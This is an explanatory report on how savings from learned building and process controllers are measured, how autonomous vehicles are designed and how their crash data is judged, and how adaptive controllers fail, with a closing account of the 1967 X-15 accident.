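A trial with a good baseline can still mismeasure the gain, and the best evidence of this comes from buildings. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling. They judged that 71% of the field demonstrations used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. The rest reported cost savings averaging 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer trials given more weight. Only 14 of the 104 papers tested RL, so these averages mostly reflect MPC without RL.

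Weather is the most obvious source of error. Suppose a plant's steam use falls by 1% for every 1 °C rise in outdoor temperature. An owner who installs a new controller in March and compares April with a February that was 8 °C colder will see steam use fall by about 8%, even if the controller does nothing. A change in feedstock can have the same effect, because a feed with fewer impurities may need less heat to purify.

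Some researchers avoid the before-and-after problem by simulating how much energy the old controller would have used in the new weather. The simulation has its own errors, which Khabbazi and colleagues say are often about as large as the 10–20% savings that advanced control typically delivers. Researchers also have to tune the simulation, and those hoping for a good result may unintentionally choose settings that make the old controller look wasteful.

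Short trials tend to overstate a new controller's savings because buildings store heat. Suppose a controller lets the rooms cool slightly, and the walls release 30 kWh of heat as they cool. In a two-day trial with a heating demand of 200 kWh, this heat looks like a 15% saving. After the trial, the old controller has to warm the walls again. Over a month with a demand of 3,000 kWh, the same 30 kWh is 1%. In the review, home trials shorter than a week reported average cost savings of 57%, compared with 22% for longer ones.

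Controlling only part of a building causes another error. If a controller lets one office cool down, heat flows in from the offices next door, and their radiators have to replace it. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, worked out how much this matters. Let $x(t)$ be how much colder the controlled room is than before, and $a(t)$ the price of heat. Let $\alpha_{\text{out}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ be the heat that passes through the outer and inner walls per degree of temperature difference. If the price changes slowly, then

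$$\text{true saving} = \alpha_{\text{out}}\int a\,x\,dt, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \alpha_{\text{in}}\int a\,x\,dt.$$

The ratio of the false part of the reported saving to the true part is $\alpha_{\text{in}}/\alpha_{\text{out}}$, which depends only on the walls. In the paper's example, the inner walls have the same area as the outer ones but let through twice as much heat, so the reported saving should be about three times the true one. For a room with no outer walls, the entire saving would be false. A simulation of five cold days gave results consistent with the predicted ratio. Heating the controlled quarter of the building cost \$1.83 less, an apparent saving of 18%, but heating the rest cost \$1.21 more, so the building as a whole saved \$0.62.

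Real savings from shifting energy use to cheaper hours reduce the relative error in the savings estimate. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, simulated a two-storey house with a heat pump over a 90-day winter, with MPC on the ground floor only. Under a tariff that varied by time of day, the ground floor appeared to save \$103 but the whole house saved \$62, so the ground-floor figure overstated the savings by 65%. An estimate based on the walls and ceiling alone would have put the overstatement at about 190%. The actual overstatement was smaller because the controller also heated the ground floor when electricity was cheap.

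Chemical plants have this boundary problem too, because their units share heat. The Yokkaichi controller saves steam partly by using more waste heat. This saves steam across the whole site only if no other unit would have used that heat.

Owners can also overestimate the gain if they install a new controller at the site that has just performed worst. A company might have 20 identical cooling plants whose monthly energy use varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the worst plant in any month will use about 9% more than the mean. If the company installs the controller there, energy use will probably fall by 8% or 9% the next month even if the controller saves nothing, because the high use was due to chance.

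Savings from running closer to a limit are harder to judge, because they can be real. Suppose a product may contain at most 1.0% impurity, and manual control leaves random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Operators might aim for 0.6%, two standard deviations below the limit. A steadier controller with a standard deviation of 0.05 points could aim for 0.9%, still two standard deviations below the limit, and would save steam because a less pure product needs less heat. A better-tuned PID loop could achieve the same saving. But if someone raises the target to 0.9% without making the control steadier, steam use falls just as much and the product exceeds the limit about 31% of the time. A trial therefore has to report violations alongside savings.

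Failed trials may also go unpublished. Among the 53 trials that passed all of Khabbazi and colleagues' checks, the worst result was a 0.4% increase in energy use. The controllers may all have worked, but researchers find it easier to publish impressive results, and vendors have even less reason to announce failures.

### A trial that could settle it

The simplest remedy for many of these errors is to run both controllers on the same plant in turns, as Luo and colleagues did with their daily switches. A week has an odd number of days, so over a fortnight each controller gets one Monday, one Tuesday and so on. Leaving out the two hours after each switch means that neither controller gets the credit or blame for the state in which the other left the plant. The overall saving is a weighted average over the groups $b$ of hours with similar weather and load:

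$$\text{saving}=\sum_b w_b\left(1-\frac{\bar E_{\text{learned},b}}{\bar E_{\text{baseline},b}}\right).$$

Here $\bar E$ is a controller's average energy use within a group, and $w_b$ is the share of time the plant spent in those conditions.

Two-hour turns may be too short for other plants. The ground floor in Khabbazi and Kircher's simulated house has a time constant of 6.4 hours, so 73% of a temperature difference would remain after two hours, and a trial there would need longer turns. On a column, the engineers would also need to compare periods with similar feed, and switching between controllers might disturb the product.

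Small savings take long trials to detect. Suppose daily energy use still varies by 10% after the correction for weather, and the days are independent. For an 80% chance of detecting a 13% saving at the usual 5% significance level, each controller needs about 10 days. For a 3% saving, each needs about 174 days, or nearly a year in total. Comparing a controller with a strong baseline gives a more useful result, but it takes a much longer trial because the saving is likely to be smaller. Researchers should at least report the uncertainty, but only 9% of the papers in Khabbazi and colleagues' review gave confidence intervals.

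The DeepMind and Trane trial compared only two controllers, so its result combines the benefit of replacing fixed rules with an optimiser and the benefit of learning the optimiser's model from data. Measuring the contribution of learning would require a third controller, such as model predictive control (MPC) with a conventionally fitted model.

### RL against MPC in the same house

One field experiment included all three. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested MPC and RL in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Every hour, each controller planned the next 24 hours and sent a temperature setpoint to a heat pump's thermostat.

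Both controllers used the same simple model structure, in which the house stores heat and loses it through a thermal resistance. Engineers fitted the MPC controller's model step by step and then kept it fixed. The RL controller learned its model and the weights in its cost function by imitating about a month of ordinary thermostat operation, then updated both every night. The controllers differed mainly in how they obtained their parameters, which makes the comparison unusually relevant to how much of the gain comes from learning.

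| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, corrected for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4–31%) | 20.9% (3–38%) |
| Energy saved, corrected for indoor temperature as well | – | 11.3% (7–15%) | 8.0% (4–12%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Estimated work to install in another house | – | 9 days | 6 days |

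RL appears to save more than MPC in the first row and less in the second, but neither difference is statistically significant. The second row excludes savings from colder rooms, which removes more than half of RL's saving. Occupants reported discomfort three times during the RL test. In the first row, the interval for the difference runs from RL saving 25 percentage points more than MPC to 20 points less, so a month of data could have missed a large advantage for either controller.

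The timing is also a weakness. Mulayim and colleagues interleaved MPC with ordinary operation in the winter of 2022–23 but ran RL two years later. Correcting for temperature does not account for other changes in the house or its occupants over those two years.

Continued learning also caused some problems. The thermostat records contained mostly constant setpoints, which gave the RL controller little variety to learn from. During the test, its estimate of solar heating became negative, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. The controller still saved energy, so it can be useful even when part of its model is wrong, but it might perform poorly on an unusually sunny day.

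Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison with a similar outcome in a commercial test building, where a form of MPC based on recorded data saved over 50% of the energy and RL saved 48%. When a controller failed there, the cause was often a communication error rather than the algorithm.

### Simulated benchmarks

Simulations can expose RL and MPC controllers to identical weather and disturbances, yet Mulayim and colleagues found conflicting results among the building studies that compare them. Much depends on the model each controller uses or trains on. If the MPC controller's model exactly matches the simulator, it has an advantage it would never have on a real plant, but with a deliberately wrong model it may perform worse than an RL agent trained on the correct one.

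In Petsagkourakis and colleagues' bioreactor study, RL beat nonlinear MPC. Bloor and colleagues attribute the result to better handling of uncertainty and model errors. But the RL policy had adapted from batch to batch, so the fairest comparison would be with an MPC controller whose model had been refitted to the same batches.

Shared test problems could make such differences easier to see. Bloor and colleagues point to PC-gym, a collection of simulated processes for RL research. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another simulator, the Industrial Benchmark, to study a hybrid of PID and RL. For a fair comparison, researchers also need to agree on how well to tune the PID loop and how accurate a model to give MPC.

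Comparing percentages across separate studies is much less reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022), an RL controller cut a plant's weekly electricity cost from \$2,214 to \$2,051 in simulation. The paper reports an 8% saving, although the reduction is 7.4% of the baseline cost. It also cites MPC savings of 9.7% and 10.8% from other studies, but those used different plants and baselines, so the figures do not show that MPC would have beaten RL on this plant.

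The baseline for a controller that keeps learning in service is the same controller with its learning frozen. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) made that comparison over 31 weeks. The controller that kept learning saved 12.6% of cooling energy compared with fixed rules, and the frozen one saved 12.8%. But the frozen controller kept the building cooler, and in cold weather other equipment had to use energy to reheat it. The cooling figures leave out that energy, so the frozen controller may not have saved more overall.

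### What RL's proponents reply

Supporters of RL can accept most of this and still argue that energy savings are the wrong test. RL might save no more energy than MPC but be preferable because it is cheaper to run or easier to install.

The computing argument for RL over MPC is strongest where MPC has to choose among many on-off decisions or use a highly nonlinear model, because most of the computation for a trained policy happens before it enters service. In the commercial test building, MPC needed the most computing while running and RL needed the most time for training. But a network trained to imitate MPC also runs fast, as Zhang and colleagues showed on a car's ECU, so speed is an argument for neural networks more than for RL in particular.

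The other argument concerns plants without a good model. In *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider RL especially suitable where engineers know little about the system in advance. Luo and colleagues make a similar case for older buildings, where a detailed physical model can cost more than it is worth. They had no accurate simulator, and their controller learned from the plant itself, although the plant supplied only about 300 samples a day. The building's manager also expected the controller to match the old rules within a few weeks.

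Most RL controllers have still relied on modelling. In every RL trial that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, the researchers first trained the agent in a simulator. Two-thirds of the MPC papers used linear models, usually with only one to three state variables per building zone. The realistic alternative to RL is therefore often MPC with a small model that engineers can fit to a few weeks of data.

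The Indiana house is better evidence for the proponents' case, because its RL controller needed no simulator. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that another house would take four days of installation work with either method, plus five days of control engineering for MPC or two for RL. These figures are for two particular controllers, each built by a doctoral student. There are few other estimates to compare them with, since only 13 of the 104 papers in the review discuss the costs or difficulties of deployment.

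Some tasks don't need RL. Bloor and colleagues note that if a process settles much faster than prices or demand change, choosing its setpoints becomes a series of separate optimisation problems, which Bayesian optimisation can solve. RL is more useful when the process and the market change at similar speeds, because each decision then affects the options available later. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) proposes a screening test that engineers can apply to a control problem before trying RL.

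Whether a small gain is worth having depends on the size of the plant. Heating Khabbazi and Kircher's simulated house costs about \$1,080 a winter under the time-of-day tariff, so a 3% advantage saves \$32, far less than the cost of three days of an engineer's time. For the column in the worked example, the learned controller uses half a tonne less steam an hour than MPC, or 4,000 tonnes less over 8,000 operating hours. At \$30 a tonne, that would save \$120,000 a year, even though the gain in a fair comparison is 7.7%, not 40%.

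## What changes when a learned system drives the vehicle?

BMW's torque agent worked from a short list of measurements, and its reward was a quantity the car's sensors could measure. Its worst mistakes wasted some battery charge. A learned system that steers and brakes has a much harder task. Eight cameras with a million pixels each deliver 24 million numbers per frame, almost none of which means anything by itself. No sensor measures how good the driving is, so engineers have no formula for the correct command. A mistake can also kill someone immediately. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a half-second delay in braking.

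### From camera images to a path

The older design divides the task into modules. Perception turns the images into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead moving at 5 m/s. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control, often a PID loop or MPC, turns that path into steering and braking commands. The planner's problem resembles MPC. Among the candidate paths $\tau$, it looks for

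$$\min_\tau\; w_1\,C_{\text{collision}}(\tau) + w_2\,C_{\text{rules}}(\tau) + w_3\,C_{\text{comfort}}(\tau),$$

where engineers write the cost terms and choose the weights.

A modular system usually contains learned parts too. Neural networks do most of the perception, because nobody can write rules that identify a cyclist from pixels. Modules let engineers log each one's output and find the one that went wrong, but each module passes on only the information its designers planned for. If a child's feet are visible under a parked van but the perception module's output includes only the van, the planner gets no information that would make it slow down.

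An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. The simplest way to train it is imitation learning, as in approximate MPC, except that the network learns to copy recorded human drivers instead of a solver. Training reduces the average squared difference between the network's path and the one the driver took. A solver can compute a command for any state, but good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

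Human drivers also make different choices in the same situation. Suppose a box is lying in the road, and half the recorded drivers steer 2 metres to the left of it and half steer 2 metres to the right. Training a network to minimise average squared error favours driving straight into the box, which gives an error of 4, over always going left, which gives an error of 8. Developers can avoid this by training the network to output several possible paths with a probability for each.

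Mixed designs keep some conventional software beside the network. The network might propose several paths while a rule checker rejects any that would hit a detected object or cross a red light. Alternatively, a complete conventional planner can run in parallel and take over when the network's path fails the check. Both arrangements depend on the data the checker receives. If it uses the same camera-based list of objects as the network, and a stopped lorry is missing from that list, it will approve a path through the lorry. Radar or lidar, which measure distance with radio waves or laser light, can give the checker separate evidence.

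### Which companies use which design

Public descriptions of these systems give little detail. Sam Abuelsamid, a market researcher who specialises in automated driving, told Observer that Tesla has shifted its entire driver-assistance software to AI models. He said that Mercedes-Benz is using Nvidia's end-to-end system, Alpamayo, starting with the new CLA, and that Lucid and Jaguar Land Rover are also adopting it. Nissan and Stellantis have announced plans to use software from the British company Wayve within the next couple of years.

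His account leaves unclear how much conventional software remains in each car. Tesla's system, for example, includes a function that is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' visibility is poor. Tesla has updated this function separately, so its software is probably not just one network. Tesla relies solely on cameras, while other companies add lidar (AP, *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature*, 2026).

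Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, says it combines modular and end-to-end learning, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi* (2026). Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suspects that Waymo is relying more on end-to-end learning, which she calls "faddish" and "still nascent". She thinks this may explain why its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The evidence, described below, is more mixed.

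### Do cars learn on the road?

As far as is publicly known, no car on sale retrains its own driving network while it drives. Cars send recordings to the manufacturer, where engineers select useful examples, retrain the network, test it and send out a new frozen version. This is called fleet retraining. The car stays at the third of this report's five levels, and the learning happens at the company.

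A fleet is useful for learning about rare events because a single car meets very few of them. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a car once every 10 million miles. A car that drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every 830 years, which is too rare to learn from. A million such cars would together meet about 1,200 a year.

The way companies and regulators handle the software is consistent with networks that stay fixed between updates. Waymo approves each release candidate before it goes into service. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, asked Tesla for the software version installed at the time of each crash and for comparisons of performance between versions. A version number would be much less informative if each car's network had kept changing since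 the last download.

The drawback of frozen software is that every car running the same version has the same faults. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

An update does not always fix the fault, either. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, and said it had fully deployed the correction by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for full deployment. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

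### Supervised systems

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system on the scale that the engineering body SAE uses for driving automation. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, drives without a human driver within a defined area. Crash rates for the two measure different things, because a supervised car's rate depends on both the software and its human driver.

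Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its drivers catch 99.9% of them. The cars will crash once every 10 million miles, instead of every 10,000 without drivers. Now suppose an update reduces the errors to one every 100,000 miles, but the drivers relax and catch only 98%. The cars now crash every 5 million miles, twice as often as before, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that this kind of overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise, another supervised system.

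NHTSA's most advanced investigation of FSD concerns crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency opened it in October 2024 and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact.

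Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This suggests that a learned component failed, since neural networks are normally used to recognise vehicles in camera images, but NHTSA has not made that finding. The case was still open in July 2026, and NHTSA's published summary doesn't identify which parts of FSD are neural networks or explain why FSD missed the vehicles.

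The nine crashes also aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. When it upgraded the case, NHTSA estimated that the investigation covered 2.4 million cars, but a rate requires the number of miles those cars drove with FSD on in poor visibility. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would provide part of that information. The number of crashes is uncertain too, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

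A second investigation, covering about 2.88 million cars, concerns FSD running red lights and entering lanes of oncoming traffic. When the investigation opened in October 2025, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to address the problem there. NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene, because some cars reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove through it.

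Reports that a system was on before a crash don't establish that it caused the crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identify three such cases in federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. In another fatal crash, in Texas in June 2026, local authorities first reported that Tesla's driver assistance was on. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) later reported the investigators' preliminary finding that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD) by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

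### Driverless systems

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety data for driverless cars. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash, whoever was at fault. The last column below is calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes against the number expected of human drivers |
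|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | About 3 against 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | About 80 against 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | About 183 against 1,024 |

The benchmark matters as much here as it does for steam savings. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and drivers in Phoenix have 1.95, so a national average would mislead. Waymo's researchers use police records from the counties where the company's cars operate, exclude motorways, and give more weight to the districts where the cars drive most.

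Researchers comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Using one crash per 200 miles as the human rate would make Waymo's cars look twice as dangerous as human drivers, even if both crashed equally often.

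The most debatable adjustment is for injury crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

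Other differences are harder to remove. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and Waymo's current cities have little snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as people in older cars with fewer safety features. That average is the right benchmark for whether Waymo has reduced crashes in these cities, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

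Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it takes its crash data from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data for others to check. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers, though its own researchers wrote them. This evidence is much stronger than most of the savings figures from industrial plants.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The 88 front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A driverless car can't always avoid being hit from behind by a human driver, though the published totals don't separate those crashes from ones in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead.

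Low crash rates don't rule out specific faults, and those faults may not lie in the learned software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading pupils in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped at first. After other vehicles passed the bus, the car sent a remote human assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo had blamed a software issue for earlier incidents. Cummings may be right about some of them, but a human error contributed to this one.

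In the same month, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. A human driver might also have hit the child, so investigators have to judge whether the car's speed was appropriate for a school area at drop-off time.

Tesla has much less driverless experience. Its head of AI told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to TechRadar's *Tesla Robotaxi crashes into bollards as Cybercab public testing looms*. A passenger in Austin later filmed one driving through a row of plastic posts. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles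 and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

Tesla also tests its Cybercab robotaxi with a human supervisor. The production version has no pedals or steering wheel. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports four Cybercab crashes in driverless service and four in supervised tests. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in the supervised tests. The driverless cars were moving at no more than about 8 km/h when they crashed, while the tests included motorway driving, so this difference doesn't show that the cars are safer without a supervisor.

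### Why road testing cannot settle rare events

A perfect record over a short distance says little about rare crashes. Suppose a car has a constant rate of $\lambda$ fatal crashes per mile. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

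If a fleet drives $n$ miles with no fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate is about $3/n$ per mile. The same rule works for any kind of event. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in three of its cities, so the rule gives an upper bound on the serious-injury crash rate in each of those cities.

| City | Driverless miles, millions | Upper bound ($3/n$), per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
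|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's data show a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot. In Los Angeles, the true rate is very probably at least 70% below the human one. In Austin, it is probably lower than the human rate, but the result only just passes this test. The Atlanta record is too short to show any improvement, because human drivers would have averaged about two such crashes over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. Combining all of Waymo's cities gives a much clearer result, provided that the cars perform similarly in each.

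Even if "zero notable incidents" meant no injuries at all, the same rule applied to Tesla's 380,000 miles would give an upper bound of 7.9 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25, so Tesla's claim would be consistent with its cars being much safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous.

Comparing fatal crash rates requires far more driving. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the US average. A company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars are no worse, and 600 million to show that they are at least twice as safe. Even if Waymo's 271 million miles had included no fatal crashes, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate.

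Software updates make the problem worse, because the calculation is valid only if the fatal crash rate stays constant. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives a new version every eight weeks, each version gets only 40 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound is 7.5 per 100 million miles. Miles from earlier versions are still useful evidence if little has changed, but retraining can alter a network's behaviour in situations where the engineers didn't intend to change it.

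Companies therefore have to judge a new version largely by other means before they release it. One of Waymo's methods compares how well the system avoids collisions with how well a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger avoids them. Engineers can also simulate a rare situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, thousands of times without waiting for it to happen on the road. Simulation only helps if the simulated child and camera images are realistic and the engineers thought of the situation.

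## What goes wrong when the machine or the controller changes?

A car's driving network stays fixed between updates while the car's tyres wear, its brakes age and dirt collects on its cameras. Chemical plants change too, as pipes clog and pumps wear out. A fixed controller can fail because the machine has changed. An adaptive controller may avoid that failure, but noise can corrupt its estimates and make it fail even on a machine that hasn't changed.

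### A plant with one number to learn

Take a reactor whose contents give off more heat as they get hotter. Let $x$ be the difference between its temperature and the setpoint, in °C. Without control, this deviation grows by 20% a minute. A pump circulates water around the reactor, and once a minute the controller changes the water's temperature by an amount $u$:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + b\,u_k.$$

The number $b$ measures how strongly the command affects the reactor. With a new pump, $b$ is 0.5. If the controller uses $u = -2x$, the deviation is multiplied each minute by

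$$1.2 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.2,$$

so an error of 1 °C shrinks to 0.2 °C and then to 0.04 °C.

If wear in the pump cuts $b$ to 0.05, the same controller gives a factor of $1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$, and an error of 1 °C grows to 2.6 °C in ten minutes and almost 11 °C in 25. This kind of distribution shift is easy to miss because, at first, the reactor's temperatures all appear in the training data and only the effect of the commands has changed. A frozen neural network would have the same problem as this simple formula. Both can tolerate some change, though. The loop is stable as long as the factor stays between −1 and 1, so with a gain of 2 the pump can lose up to 80% of its effect before the temperature runs away.

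An adaptive controller can do better by estimating $b$ while the plant runs. If engineers already know the 1.2, each minute of operation gives an estimate

$$\hat b = \frac{x_{k+1} - 1.2\,x_k}{u_k}.$$

Setting the gain to $1/\hat b$ makes the factor 0.2 whenever the estimate $\hat b$ is right. For the worn pump, the gain rises from 2 to 20, so the factor is again $1.2 - 20 \times 0.05 = 0.2$.

### Why quiet operation is dangerous

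The trouble starts when the pump is fine and the reactor is almost exactly at its setpoint. Suppose the sensor makes a single error and reads 0.09 °C too high. If the deviation was 5 °C, the command was −10, the true new deviation is 1 °C and the sensor shows 1.09 °C. The estimate is then

$$\hat b = \frac{1.09 - 6}{-10} = 0.491,$$

which is close enough. But if the deviation was only 0.1 °C, the command was −0.2, the true new deviation is 0.02 °C and the sensor shows 0.11 °C. The same sensor error now gives

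$$\hat b = \frac{0.11 - 0.12}{-0.2} = 0.05.$$

That is the value for the worn pump, so the controller raises its gain to 20. The true $b$ is still 0.5, and the factor becomes $1.2 - 20 \times 0.5 = -8.8$. Every correction overshoots the setpoint and leaves an error 8.8 times as large on the other side.

The estimator lacked what control engineers call persistent excitation. The commands have to vary enough, in every stretch of time, to determine the parameters. For this plant, there must be some window length $N$ and some fixed $\alpha > 0$ such that

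$$\sum_{i=k}^{k+N} u_i^2 \ge \alpha \quad\text{for every } k.$$

Good control makes this condition harder to meet, because the better a controller holds the setpoint, the smaller its commands become and the less information they provide about the plant.

Practical estimators average over many measurements, so a single bad reading does less harm. But they also have to discount old data, or they would be too slow to detect real wear. If an estimator discounts its data by 5% a minute, then after 100 minutes without an informative disturbance, the data from the last one has only 0.6% of its original weight. The estimate then depends almost entirely on recent noise and can drift.

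Suppose the estimate has drifted to 0.05 and needs three minutes to recover. A deviation of 0.02 °C becomes −0.18 °C, then 1.5 °C, then −13.6 °C. These swings are much larger than the sensor noise, so the estimate returns to 0.5, the gain falls back to 2 and the reactor settles within a few minutes. The drift can then begin again, a pattern engineers call bursting. An operator would see long periods of excellent control interrupted by violent oscillations with no obvious cause.

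*Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that bursting can occur in several widely known estimation algorithms, so it isn't the fault of one badly written estimator. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, derived a limit on the worst-case performance of a wide class of such algorithms when they lack enough excitation.

### The X-15 accident

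The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet (14 km), and it could climb above 350,000 feet (107 km), where there is almost no air for its control surfaces to push against. For its control system, $b$ went from a normal value to nearly zero and back within minutes.

Two of the three X-15s had control systems with gains that the pilot could select. The third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 set its gain without measuring the air. The controller raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. The reactor is at the verge of instability when its factor is −1, which happens at a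 gain of 4.4 for the new pump and 44 for the worn one. A controller that stays just below that point has a suitable gain for either pump without estimating $b$.

This worked well for most of the programme. In 65 flights, only two persistent failures affected the system's performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. When engineers coated one half of the horizontal tail with half an inch of experimental material, the aircraft handled as before. Pilots preferred the adaptive controller in very thin air and during re-entry, and rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in other phases of flight.

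But the gain wasn't always right. Electrical noise, turbulence or a sharp command from the pilot could drive it too low. It could also stay too high as the aircraft descended into thicker air, because slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the small oscillation that was supposed to bring it down. Large commands made this worse by saturating the electronics, which hid the oscillation, so the controller raised the gain further. On two flights, the pilot briefly lost control in roll.

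On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 to a peak of 266,000 feet (81 km), according to NASA's short history of the flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what happened:

- At 10:31:07, a minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing tip began to arc. It disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes, during which Adams had no reliable control.
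- Warning lights showed that the computer feeding his instruments had malfunctioned, and the nose drifted to the right. Ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good.
- At 10:33:05, Adams switched to direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. His main attitude display had two modes, and his responses suggest that he read it as if it were in the other one.
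- At 10:34:01, he reported a spin. By 10:34:30, the aircraft had come out of the spin and was diving upside down at 45 degrees.
- At 10:34:37, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. It drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second.
- At 10:34:54, the aircraft began to break up. Adams was killed.

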